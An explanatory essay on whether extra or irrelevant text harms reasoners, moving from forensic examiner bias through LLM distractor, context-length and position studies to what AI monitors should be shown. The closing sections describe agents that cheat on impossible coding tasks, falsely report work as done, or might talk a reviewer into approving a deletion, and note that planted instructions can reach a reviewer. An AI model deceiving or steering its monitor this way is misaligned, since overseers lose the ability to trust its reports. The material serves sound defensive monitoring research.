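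Later studies mostly found the same. In a 2019 review, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found that details about the suspect or the crime had influenced examiners' conclusions in nine of the eleven studies that tested for it. The exceptions include work by José Kerstholt and colleagues, who found no such influence on experts comparing shoe prints or bullets.

These experiments do not fully justify the policy they are used to support. The story told to Dror's experts was false, and an ideal agent who believed it would also have become less willing to declare a match. The experiments show that examiners use what they hear, but not that the true contents of police files would make them less accurate. Most confessions are presumably evidence of guilt, so an examiner who took them into account might well name the right person more often.

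The best argument for withholding them holds even if they make the examiner more accurate. Suppose the odds of guilt start out even, and a fingerprint and a confession each independently favour guilt by 4 to 1. A jury that hears about both should reach odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if the examiner has let the confession sway her, she may report the fingerprint as evidence of 16 to 1. The jury then counts the confession a second time and reaches 64 to 1, or 98.5%. An examiner can therefore make her own conclusion more reliable and still leave the court worse informed, which the legal scholar William Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

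Some practitioners object that blind examiners lose facts they need. For example, the shape of the surface that carried a print may explain why the print looks distorted. *Sequential unmasking* is a compromise in which the examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down what she sees before she looks at the suspect's sample. She may receive further details later, but her notes show what she concluded before she had them.

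## Experiments with language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times, with and without extra text, and no attempt affects the next. Researchers can therefore isolate the harm from extra text better than they can with people. They have separated three effects: irrelevant content can mislead a model, a long input can weaken its reasoning even if the added text is blank, and how well it uses a passage may depend on where the passage appears.

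### How a model reads

A model's *context* is all the text it works from, including instructions, documents, the question and whatever it has already written. The model splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in many layers using a step called *attention*. For each token, the model scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to their weights.

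In standard attention, each weight is proportional to e^score, so it can be tiny but never zero. Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs and scores 5 higher than all the others, which score the same.

| Other tokens | Weight on the useful token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

To keep the weight at 60% among 10,000 other tokens, the useful token's lead would have to rise from 5 to 9.6. Real models run many attention steps side by side and can learn large leads, so they can come close to ignoring useless text. But they have to learn to do this, and they have to work out from the text itself which parts are useless. In Savage's argument, an ideal agent can ignore useless information without any of this work. Some recent models use *sparse attention*, which skips parts of the text, but the model still has to pick the right parts to skip.

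### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested many variants of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model has to work out what she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. When the added sentence was about Maria's neighbour buying shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96 with one prompting technique and $960 with another.

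The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Technique | Original problem | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence added, with instruction to ignore | Sentence added, majority of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Break into smaller problems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Write a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 74.6% |

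With step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every variant it received.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their techniques had solved, and on a wider set step-by-step reasoning was right only about 60% of the time. Some of the chosen problems had therefore been solved by luck, and any change of wording might have led to a wrong answer. Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this bias. Step-by-step accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was about something unrelated and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic.

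A habit learned in training would explain much of this. School problems seldom contain numbers that don't matter, so a model trained on many of them may learn to use every number in a problem. People who expect a speaker to mention only relevant facts make a similar mistake. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy, as did showing it a worked example containing an irrelevant sentence. Codex could also ignore the irrelevant sentence in a problem some of the time, since at least one of 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of problems.

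### More distractors

Later benchmarks vary the number of irrelevant statements, or *distractors*. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another, then added between 1 and 15 quantities irrelevant to the answer. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Yang and colleagues also found that training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, even on types of problem they had not trained on, which supports the view that ignoring irrelevant information is a learned skill.

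Adding distractors also makes the input longer. *QMFOL* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content, using logic puzzles with up to 20 irrelevant rules. Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant rules grew. But Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, lost little accuracy when the puzzles instead included 600 tokens of the phrase "Unimportant Content". The drop therefore came mostly from the content of the rules. Some answers also changed from wrong to right with distractors, though more changed from right to wrong.

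Many newer models, even small ones, reason well despite irrelevant information. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow four steps of logic among irrelevant rules. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and three, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, was 90% accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which reasons at length before answering, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

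### Text that looks relevant

Distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on eleven datasets. The added distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat or a *hard negative*, which is a passage a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows some scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025.

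| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

The harm differs greatly between models. On the questions that need several documents, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 51 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 7. An ideal reader might also do worse with hard negatives. If one contains plausible but wrong details, a reader who thinks it is a genuine document has reason to believe them, as the fingerprint examiners had reason to believe the story about the Madrid bombings.

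Two of the paper's claims are stronger than its data. Lee and colleagues cite the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on stereotypes as evidence that random text can make a model misbehave, but hard negatives caused it, and a random document lowered the score by only 4 points. They also report a loss of up to 80%, for a small model based on Llama. That figure comes from the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply, and this model's customer-service score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its scores fell by 45%.

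Lee and colleagues also measured attention in a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with irrelevant text added. The model gave the irrelevant tokens much more weight when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This is consistent with the model being unable to ignore irrelevant information, although a model that is already failing for some other reason might also attend to more of the text.

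### Length alone

Adding even blank text to a language model's input can lower its accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them. When filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

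The filler in that test was ordinary essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2. Finally, the researchers *masked* the filler, blocking all attention to it. The model could then use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but with a gap of 30,000 tokens between them.

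| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, masked gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, masked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School arithmetic | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The mask kept the model from attending to the irrelevant text, so a failure to ignore that text cannot explain these losses. The remaining explanation is the distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues link the result to earlier work that attributes such losses to training, in which some distances between tokens are much more common than others. A model can then find a distant fact and still reason poorly with it, so its effective range can be shorter than its advertised limit.

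Distance is only one cause of the drop in accuracy. When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the facts, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The facts were next to the question, as in the short version, but the model could attend to the spaces. The title's "length alone" therefore seems to cover two problems, unfamiliar distances and attention to empty tokens. Llama and Mistral represent position by how far apart two tokens are, so masked filler placed before the facts should make no difference.

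The larger commercial models in the study lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between facts and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and between 0 and 3.1 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on arithmetic and lost at most 3.9 on any task. A third model, Claude, has identical figures for two tasks, which looks like a copying error, so its results are best ignored.

### Position

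In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a document that contained the answer to a question, placed at different positions among irrelevant documents. Models did best when the relevant document came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle, and the effect became known as *lost in the middle*.

Models neglect the middle of their input partly because of how they work. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises evidence that models give extra weight to tokens at both ends of the input, regardless of meaning. The first few tokens also act as *attention sinks*, which receive weight that the model doesn't need elsewhere. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives mathematically that the middle of the input has the least influence even in an untrained model.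 In its experiment, the first hundred steps of training widened the gap in influence between the middle and the end. The paper calls the weakness in the middle inevitable, but recent large models hardly show it, so later training must be able to offset most of it.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Liu's test with newer models, 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. They placed the document containing the answer in five different positions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

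| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The best of five scores will exceed the worst by chance even if position makes no difference, so gaps of two or three points may mean little. The test was also fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random and unrelated to the question, whereas a real search tool returns passages that resemble the question. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Florin Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position matters little in realistic searches, where it affects distracting passages as much as useful ones.

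Position still matters a lot when the surrounding text looks like the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school arithmetic problem either in the middle or at the end of the input. They filled the rest with similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or ordinary prose. The table pairs older and newer models from the same four companies and shows the percentage of problems solved.

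| Model | Solved problems as filler (64,000 tokens): end | Middle | Unsolved problems as filler (8,000 tokens): end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
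| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

Each figure comes from 50 problems, so differences of about ten points may be chance. But the two kinds of filler clearly give different results. With solved problems as filler, three of the four newer models do about as well when the target problem is in the middle as when it is at the end, but with unsolved problems as filler, all four do much worse in the middle. With ordinary prose as filler, four of the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all but a small Qwen model, showed almost no effect of position at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

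The errors suggest why. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models could do the arithmetic but often solved the wrong problem. In ordinary use the request usually comes last, so a model may learn to use position to identify what to answer, in which case position works like a nuisance variable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate an effect of position from confusion between similar questions.

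One remedy is to leave the problem in the middle of the input and add a copy at the end, which removes nothing. When Zhang and colleagues did this at 8,000 tokens, all nine models scored within 4 points of their usual score with the problem at the end. The copy added no new information, so it helped only by changing the form of the input, as a recoding does. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested regained the accuracy they had with the problem at the end, while the other two fell 10 and 12 points short.

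Language models don't always perform worst in the middle of a long document. In *MGAL* (2026), a long-document benchmark, models did worst in the middle when restoring missing words or paragraphs, but most did best there when restoring a sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues, such as words shared with neighbouring sentences, rather than to a better understanding of the middle.

### Very long inputs

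The effects of irrelevant text and position have shrunk most on inputs of moderate length. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. They averaged each model's performance over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and again over lengths up to a million. The second score was lower by an average of 24.3%, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

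The loss also depended on the task.

| Task | Model | Lengths up to 128,000 | Lengths up to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items in a long conversation | GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| Finding items in a long conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 49.7 |
| Finding the passages that answer a question | GPT-5.2 | 74.9 | 30.5 |

The same two models scored about 98 over the full range on a task where the model learns to classify items from many labelled examples. They could use a very long input well when all of it was useful, but had trouble picking out a few items from many similar ones.

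The two columns differ in more than length. In the conversation task, longer inputs contain more text that could be confused with the right item. Huang and colleagues also cut text from the middle of inputs that exceeded a model's limit, so some losses may come from missing evidence.

Newer models have continued to improve. Agentpedia reports figures from Anthropic's system card for a task that requires tracing connections through a network that grows with the input. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. A filter could not simply shorten this input, because any connection might be part of the answer.

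### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Li and colleagues' document test, reasoning made the accuracy of two DeepSeek models more even across positions. Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of these, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document. Huang and colleagues found that 11 of 15 reasoning models lost less than 25% when inputs grew to a million tokens, while models without reasoning lost 20% to 60%. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so this comparison does not show that the reasoning itself caused the difference.

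Writing out the relevant facts also moves them to the end of the context, close to where the model will use them. But the reasoning itself adds text to the context. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated mathematics problems one after another in the same context. Open models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems, apparently because their own earlier work interfered. Golikov and colleagues suggest that future models should clear their context between steps.

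Lee and colleagues go further and argue that more reasoning makes models worse when distractors are present. They found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more and were right less often. But a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. To show that the extra reasoning does harm, an experiment would need to change the amount of reasoning while keeping the distractor the same. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three of the four newer models reasoned before answering, and all three still did much worse in the middle of unsolved problems.

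### Filtering before answering

The short versions in these experiments show what an ideal filter could achieve, because they keep exactly what the model needs. Such a filter would have raised Codex's score by 22.6 points on the arithmetic problems and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 51 points against the hard negatives. But a real filter would have to identify the irrelevant text, which the people who made the short versions already knew.

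Du and colleagues had a model filter its own input. They first asked it to recite everything relevant, then gave it only the recited text and the question in a fresh context. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on school arithmetic when essays were added as filler.

| Tokens of filler | Answer directly | Recite, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
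| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting raised accuracy by 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove, so shortening the input cannot explain the whole benefit. The model answered from the recited text alone, so if it had always recited the problem perfectly, the amount of filler would have made no difference. But accuracy in the right-hand column fell from 76.2% to 66.7% as the filler grew, which suggests that omissions and mistakes in reciting lowered accuracy by up to about 10 points. The 31.2-point gain at the longest length is net of that loss.

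On two more realistic tasks that required GPT-4o to answer questions from a collection of documents, the same method improved its score by 0 to 4 points. Du and colleagues did not report results on these tasks for the smaller models, because those models failed to find the evidence and did worse than when they answered directly. A self-filter therefore helps a model that is good at finding facts but bad at using them across a long text, and does not help a model that cannot find them.

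Lee and colleagues tried three methods in which a language model refines its instructions or keeps organised notes, but none made models noticeably more robust. The methods often left some noise in and sometimes discarded information the task needed. Because a language model does the filtering, distractors can mislead it too. Giving models a search tool and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones, partly because the models relied on whatever the tools returned and ran further searches based on misleading text.

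The same arithmetic applies when a second model selects the passages. Let a be the accuracy when the extract contains everything needed, b the accuracy with the full text, c the accuracy when the filter has dropped something essential, and k the chance that it keeps everything essential. If the filter also removes all the harmful text, it helps when

k × a + (1 − k) × c > b

which means that k must exceed (b − c)/(a − c). The table assumes that the model always fails without the evidence, so that c is 0.

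| Case | Clean text (a) | Full text (b) | How often the filter must keep the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 26,250 tokens of essays | 70.6% | 35.5% | 50% |
| Codex, one irrelevant sentence | 95.0% | 72.4% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, 30,000 spaces | 87.8% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, random document | 84.0% | 81.0% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard negative | 84.0% | 33.0% | 39% |

As models get better at ignoring useless text, a filter has to be more reliable to be worth using. It must also keep every passage an answer depends on. If there are four, and the filter keeps each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps all four only 81% of the time. The hard negatives in the last row are the text a filter is most likely to let through, because they resemble useful evidence, so that row is a harder case for a filter than it looks.

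Training a model to ignore distractors avoids the risk of dropping evidence. Lee and colleagues trained models by trial and error on noisy inputs, rewarding them for correct answers and for quoting the useful part of the text. This raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B with hard negatives from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, and a prompt meant to help the model search its input raised it only to 25.0. Training the model to imitate example answers lowered the score to 16.7.

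### When extra text helps

Some text that looks irrelevant helps a model answer correctly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the main language of Russia is Russian came first, they shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence shows what kind of answer the writer wants, but a filter that kept only facts about Argentina would have removed it. But unrelated or random text usually made the right answer slightly less likely.

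In 2024 Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents to search results could raise accuracy, while related passages that did not contain the answer lowered it. An ideal reader would gain nothing from random text, so the benefit must come from how a particular model processes its input, and there is no reason to expect it in other models.

The full text helps more reliably when the answer depends on all of it. One task in *ATLAS* requires a model to combine facts scattered throughout a long input, for example to compare how often different things occur. If a filter keeps only the passages that look most relevant, the model may count every occurrence in them correctly and still give the wrong total.

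## What an AI monitor should be shown

A monitor that checks an AI system's work can receive the full record, one part of it, a summary, or selected extracts. For a *coding agent*, a language model that writes and runs software, the full record contains the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, its commands, their results, and its messages to the user. An ideal monitor would do at least as well with this record as with anything made from it. Real monitors are bounded agents, and long or distracting text can lower their accuracy. What to show a monitor therefore depends on how much accuracy it loses by reading the full record and how often a shorter version would leave out evidence it needs.

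### How reliable a filter has to be

The break-even rule for filtering a language model's input also applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of problems from full records, 80% from extracts that contain the evidence, and none from extracts that lack it. Filtering then helps only if k, the chance that the filter keeps the evidence, is above 0.60/0.80, or 75%. If a stronger monitor catches 78% from full records and the same 80% from extracts that contain the evidence, k must be above 0.78/0.80, or 97.5%.

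| Filter keeps the evidence | Caught from extracts | Weaker monitor's gain over full records | Stronger monitor's gain over full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 56% | −4 points | −22 points |
| 75% | 60% | 0 | −18 |
| 90% | 72% | +12 | −6 |
| 97.5% | 78% | +18 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | +20 | +2 |

The stronger monitor can gain at most 2 points from a perfect filter, and it loses 6 points with a filter that drops the evidence one time in ten. A filter that helped last year's monitor may therefore do harm after an upgrade.

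The calculation assumes that the monitor misses every problem whose main evidence was dropped. If it still caught 20% of these problems, perhaps because the agent's later commands looked odd, the thresholds would fall to 66.7% and 96.7%.

It also assumes that the monitor raises false alarms equally often with extracts and with full records. It could easily raise more with extracts, since a command can look worse out of context, and a monitor may treat the fact that a filter picked a passage as a sign of trouble. Suppose ten sessions in 10,000 contain a problem, and the filter keeps the evidence 90% of the time. The weaker monitor then catches 7.2 problems on average with extracts, compared with 6 with full records. But if its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, investigators also receive about 100 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra problem caught. A fair test would adjust the monitor's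 threshold until it raises false alarms at the same rate with both, and then compare how many problems it catches with each.

A much worse filter can be worth using when the budget is limited. If the budget allows the stronger monitor to read the full records of only half the sessions, it catches 39% of all problems. If the same money paid for it to read extracts from every session, the filter would need to keep the evidence only 49% of the time for the monitor to do as well. The filter still has to read everything, so this works only if filtering is much cheaper than monitoring.

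The hardest number to estimate is k, the share of problems for which the filter keeps the evidence. Suppose nine problems in ten are of familiar kinds, for which the filter keeps the evidence 98% of the time, and the rest are of kinds nobody foresaw, for which it keeps the evidence half the time. In a test on familiar problems, the stronger monitor would catch 78.4% from extracts, slightly more than from full records. Over all problems, k is 93.2% and the monitor catches 74.6%, assuming it reads both kinds equally well. That is less than it catches from full records, so adopting the filter because of the test result would make monitoring worse.

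Even for familiar problems, designers need many test cases. To be 95% confident that k is above 97.5%, they need to see the filter keep the evidence in 119 problems without a miss. If one session in a thousand contains a problem, a random sample would need about 119,000 sessions to include that many. Designers therefore have to collect past incidents or invent new ones, which brings back the bias towards problems they already know about.

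### Ordinary checking tasks

Automated fact-checkers often split a long text into single claims and check each one separately. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a checker that also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, then searches the web for evidence. On about 16,000 claims, it agreed with human raters 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 76. Measuring the benefit of splitting would require comparing these results with those of the same checker reading unsplit text. Qisheng Hu and colleagues found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that splitting makes each check easier but introduces errors of its own, so it sometimes improves fact-checking and sometimes worsens it.

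Those errors can also violate the assumption of equal false alarms. If splitting makes 3% of true claims look false, an accurate text of 20 claims has a 46% chance of appearing to contain an error. Splitting can also hide a real error. "He left the firm" and "the fraud came to light" may both be true even if the original text wrongly implies that he left because of the fraud.

A code reviewer can be shown only the changed lines or the whole program. Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it returns an empty list where it used to report an error. The change looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that another file relies on the error. If 30% of bugs are like this, and a reviewer shown only the changed lines misses all of them but catches 80% of the others, it catches 56% overall. A reviewer that catches 60% of all bugs when shown the whole program would do better, even though the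 extra code distracts it. It might be better still to use a tool that follows references through the program and adds only the code that uses the changed function, because that is the code such bugs affect.

Language models also judge other models' answers, and extra material has both helped and hurt them at this task. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It was misled into accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, although it could often solve the same problems alone. When the researchers told it to reason before judging, it failed in 6 trials. When they had it solve each problem before seeing the answers, then judge them with its own solution alongside, it failed in 3.

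The improvement came from hiding the answers while GPT-4 formed its own view. GPT-4's own solution contained no information that an ideal judge could not have worked out from the question, and the final input was longer than the original. Forensic examiners follow the same order when they describe a crime-scene trace before looking at the suspect's sample. Neither method requires discarding information permanently.

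The same researchers took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2. Removing the repetition would have helped the two weaker judges a lot and GPT-4 very little. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) found that many monitors of AI agents did better with less information, and that filtering helped more when they had longer reasoning to read.

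### Reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) tested whether monitors should see this reasoning by giving them either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The monitor had to predict whether the agent's behaviour had some property. Its score was the share of cases with the property that it flagged, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it cleared. Flagging every case scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

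The tests covered three kinds of question. Some were about which method the agent had used. One physics problem was to find a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels, and human experts had listed three valid methods. All three give the same answer, so only the agent's working shows which one it used. Other questions were about an outcome, such as whether the agent had cheated. For these, the researchers set coding tasks that no honest program could complete, so any agent whose program passed a task's tests must have cheated.

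A third kind tested whether something in the input had influenced the agent. Suppose the researchers add a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is D, and the agent picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 points, but nobody can tell which individual answers it changed. Guan and colleagues therefore gave a monitor full marks for detection if it blamed the hint in at least 71% (60/85) of the cases where the agent picked D after seeing it. The monitor still lost marks if it blamed the hint for answers the agent gave without seeing it.

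Monitors generally did best when shown everything and worst when shown only actions. They did much better with only the reasoning than with only the actions, even though the reasoning left out the final answer. Most of these comparisons used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, which was a strong monitor when the paper appeared. Any distraction from the extra text mattered less than the evidence in it.

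OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, reports that scores rose faster with extra monitoring effort when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint, also helped, but less so when the monitor saw only the agent's reply and not the reasoning behind it.

These comparisons remove whole parts of the record, so they do not test a filter that picks the relevant lines from every part. Such a filter could still work better than the full record. The comparisons do show that a filter that always drops the reasoning can discard a lot of useful evidence. But when an agent's tools had failed and it told the user that the work was done, the reasoning often contained no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that a lie this simple needs no planning, so the agent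 may never write about it.

OpenAI cautions that each test concerns one narrow property and may not resemble real use. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent. Designers who choose an input for today's monitors will therefore have to retest it as the monitor's skill and the contents of the record change.

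### A reviewer that does not read the explanation

Anthropic made almost the opposite choice for one of its own monitors. Claude Code, its coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before each risky action, and users approved nearly every request. In *auto mode*, a language model reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what this reviewer reads.

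| Part of the record | Does the reviewer read it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes |
| The agent's commands and other tool calls | Yes |
| The agent's messages and reasoning | No |
| The agent's descriptions of its own tool calls | No |
| Files, web pages and command results the agent received | No |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they might persuade the reviewer to approve something it should block. An agent could write that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion. An ideal reviewer would account for the agent's incentive to get approval, but a bounded one might believe the claim. Files and web pages can be worse, because an outsider can plant instructions in them. The reviewer rarely needs to see files or web pages. If the agent is about to send passwords to an unknown website and the user never asked for that, the reviewer can refuse without knowing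 what prompted the attempt.

Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the results of its commands, but the reviewer then did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. The company's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the judgment. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things users had plainly asked for. This version fails the condition of equal false alarms, because a reviewer that isn't shown what the user asked for can be safe only by refusing more often.

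Anthropic does not give figures for these alternatives, so the size of the differences is unknown. But the result does not contradict Guan and colleagues, because the monitors had different tasks. A reviewer needs the request and the command to judge whether a user authorised the command. Judging whether a hint influenced an answer requires some trace of how the agent reached it, and the agent's reasoning is the most likely place to find one.

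The filter removes some evidence. When an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss to keep planted instructions from reaching the reviewer.

A similar gap appears when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The second agent's record contains the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic addresses this by checking the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible, and by reviewing the second agent's whole history of actions once that agent finishes.

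Anthropic has since given the reviewer carefully chosen additional information. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer now receives information about whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also gets a description of those changes. These facts come from the system the agent works on, not from the agent's account of its work, so they add information missing from the record.

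With this extra context and new rules about sensitive data, the reviewer missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, supplied the attacks and kept some hidden from Anthropic. Among the hidden attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic changed the context and the rules together and gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the reviewer may have become better informed, stricter, or both.

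### Summaries and layers

Anthropic has used summaries for a different purpose. In 2025 it described how it reviews *computer use*, in which Claude operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It summarises each interaction, then summarises groups of those summaries to give human reviewers an overview. Some misuse is visible only in the overview. A click farm, for example, may consist of thousands of ordinary visits to web pages. No extract from a single visit would reveal it, and a person could not read all the visits in full. A summary of many records can therefore show a monitor evidence that it would never see together if it read one full record at a time.

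A model writing a summary rewords the record, so the summary, unlike an extract, may state something the record does not support. It may also repeat an agent's favourable account of its own work. A reviewer can check an extract by finding the same words in the record, but has to read the underlying interactions to check a summary.

OpenAI gives the monitor of its internal coding agents much more information. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and received the whole conversation, including everything the agent had seen. It reviewed sessions after they ended, analysed the agents' tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people.

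OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring the company had by October 2026: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally, not the text it writes. Probes can therefore pick up evidence that is missing from the transcript, so even a full transcript is only part of what a monitor could be shown.

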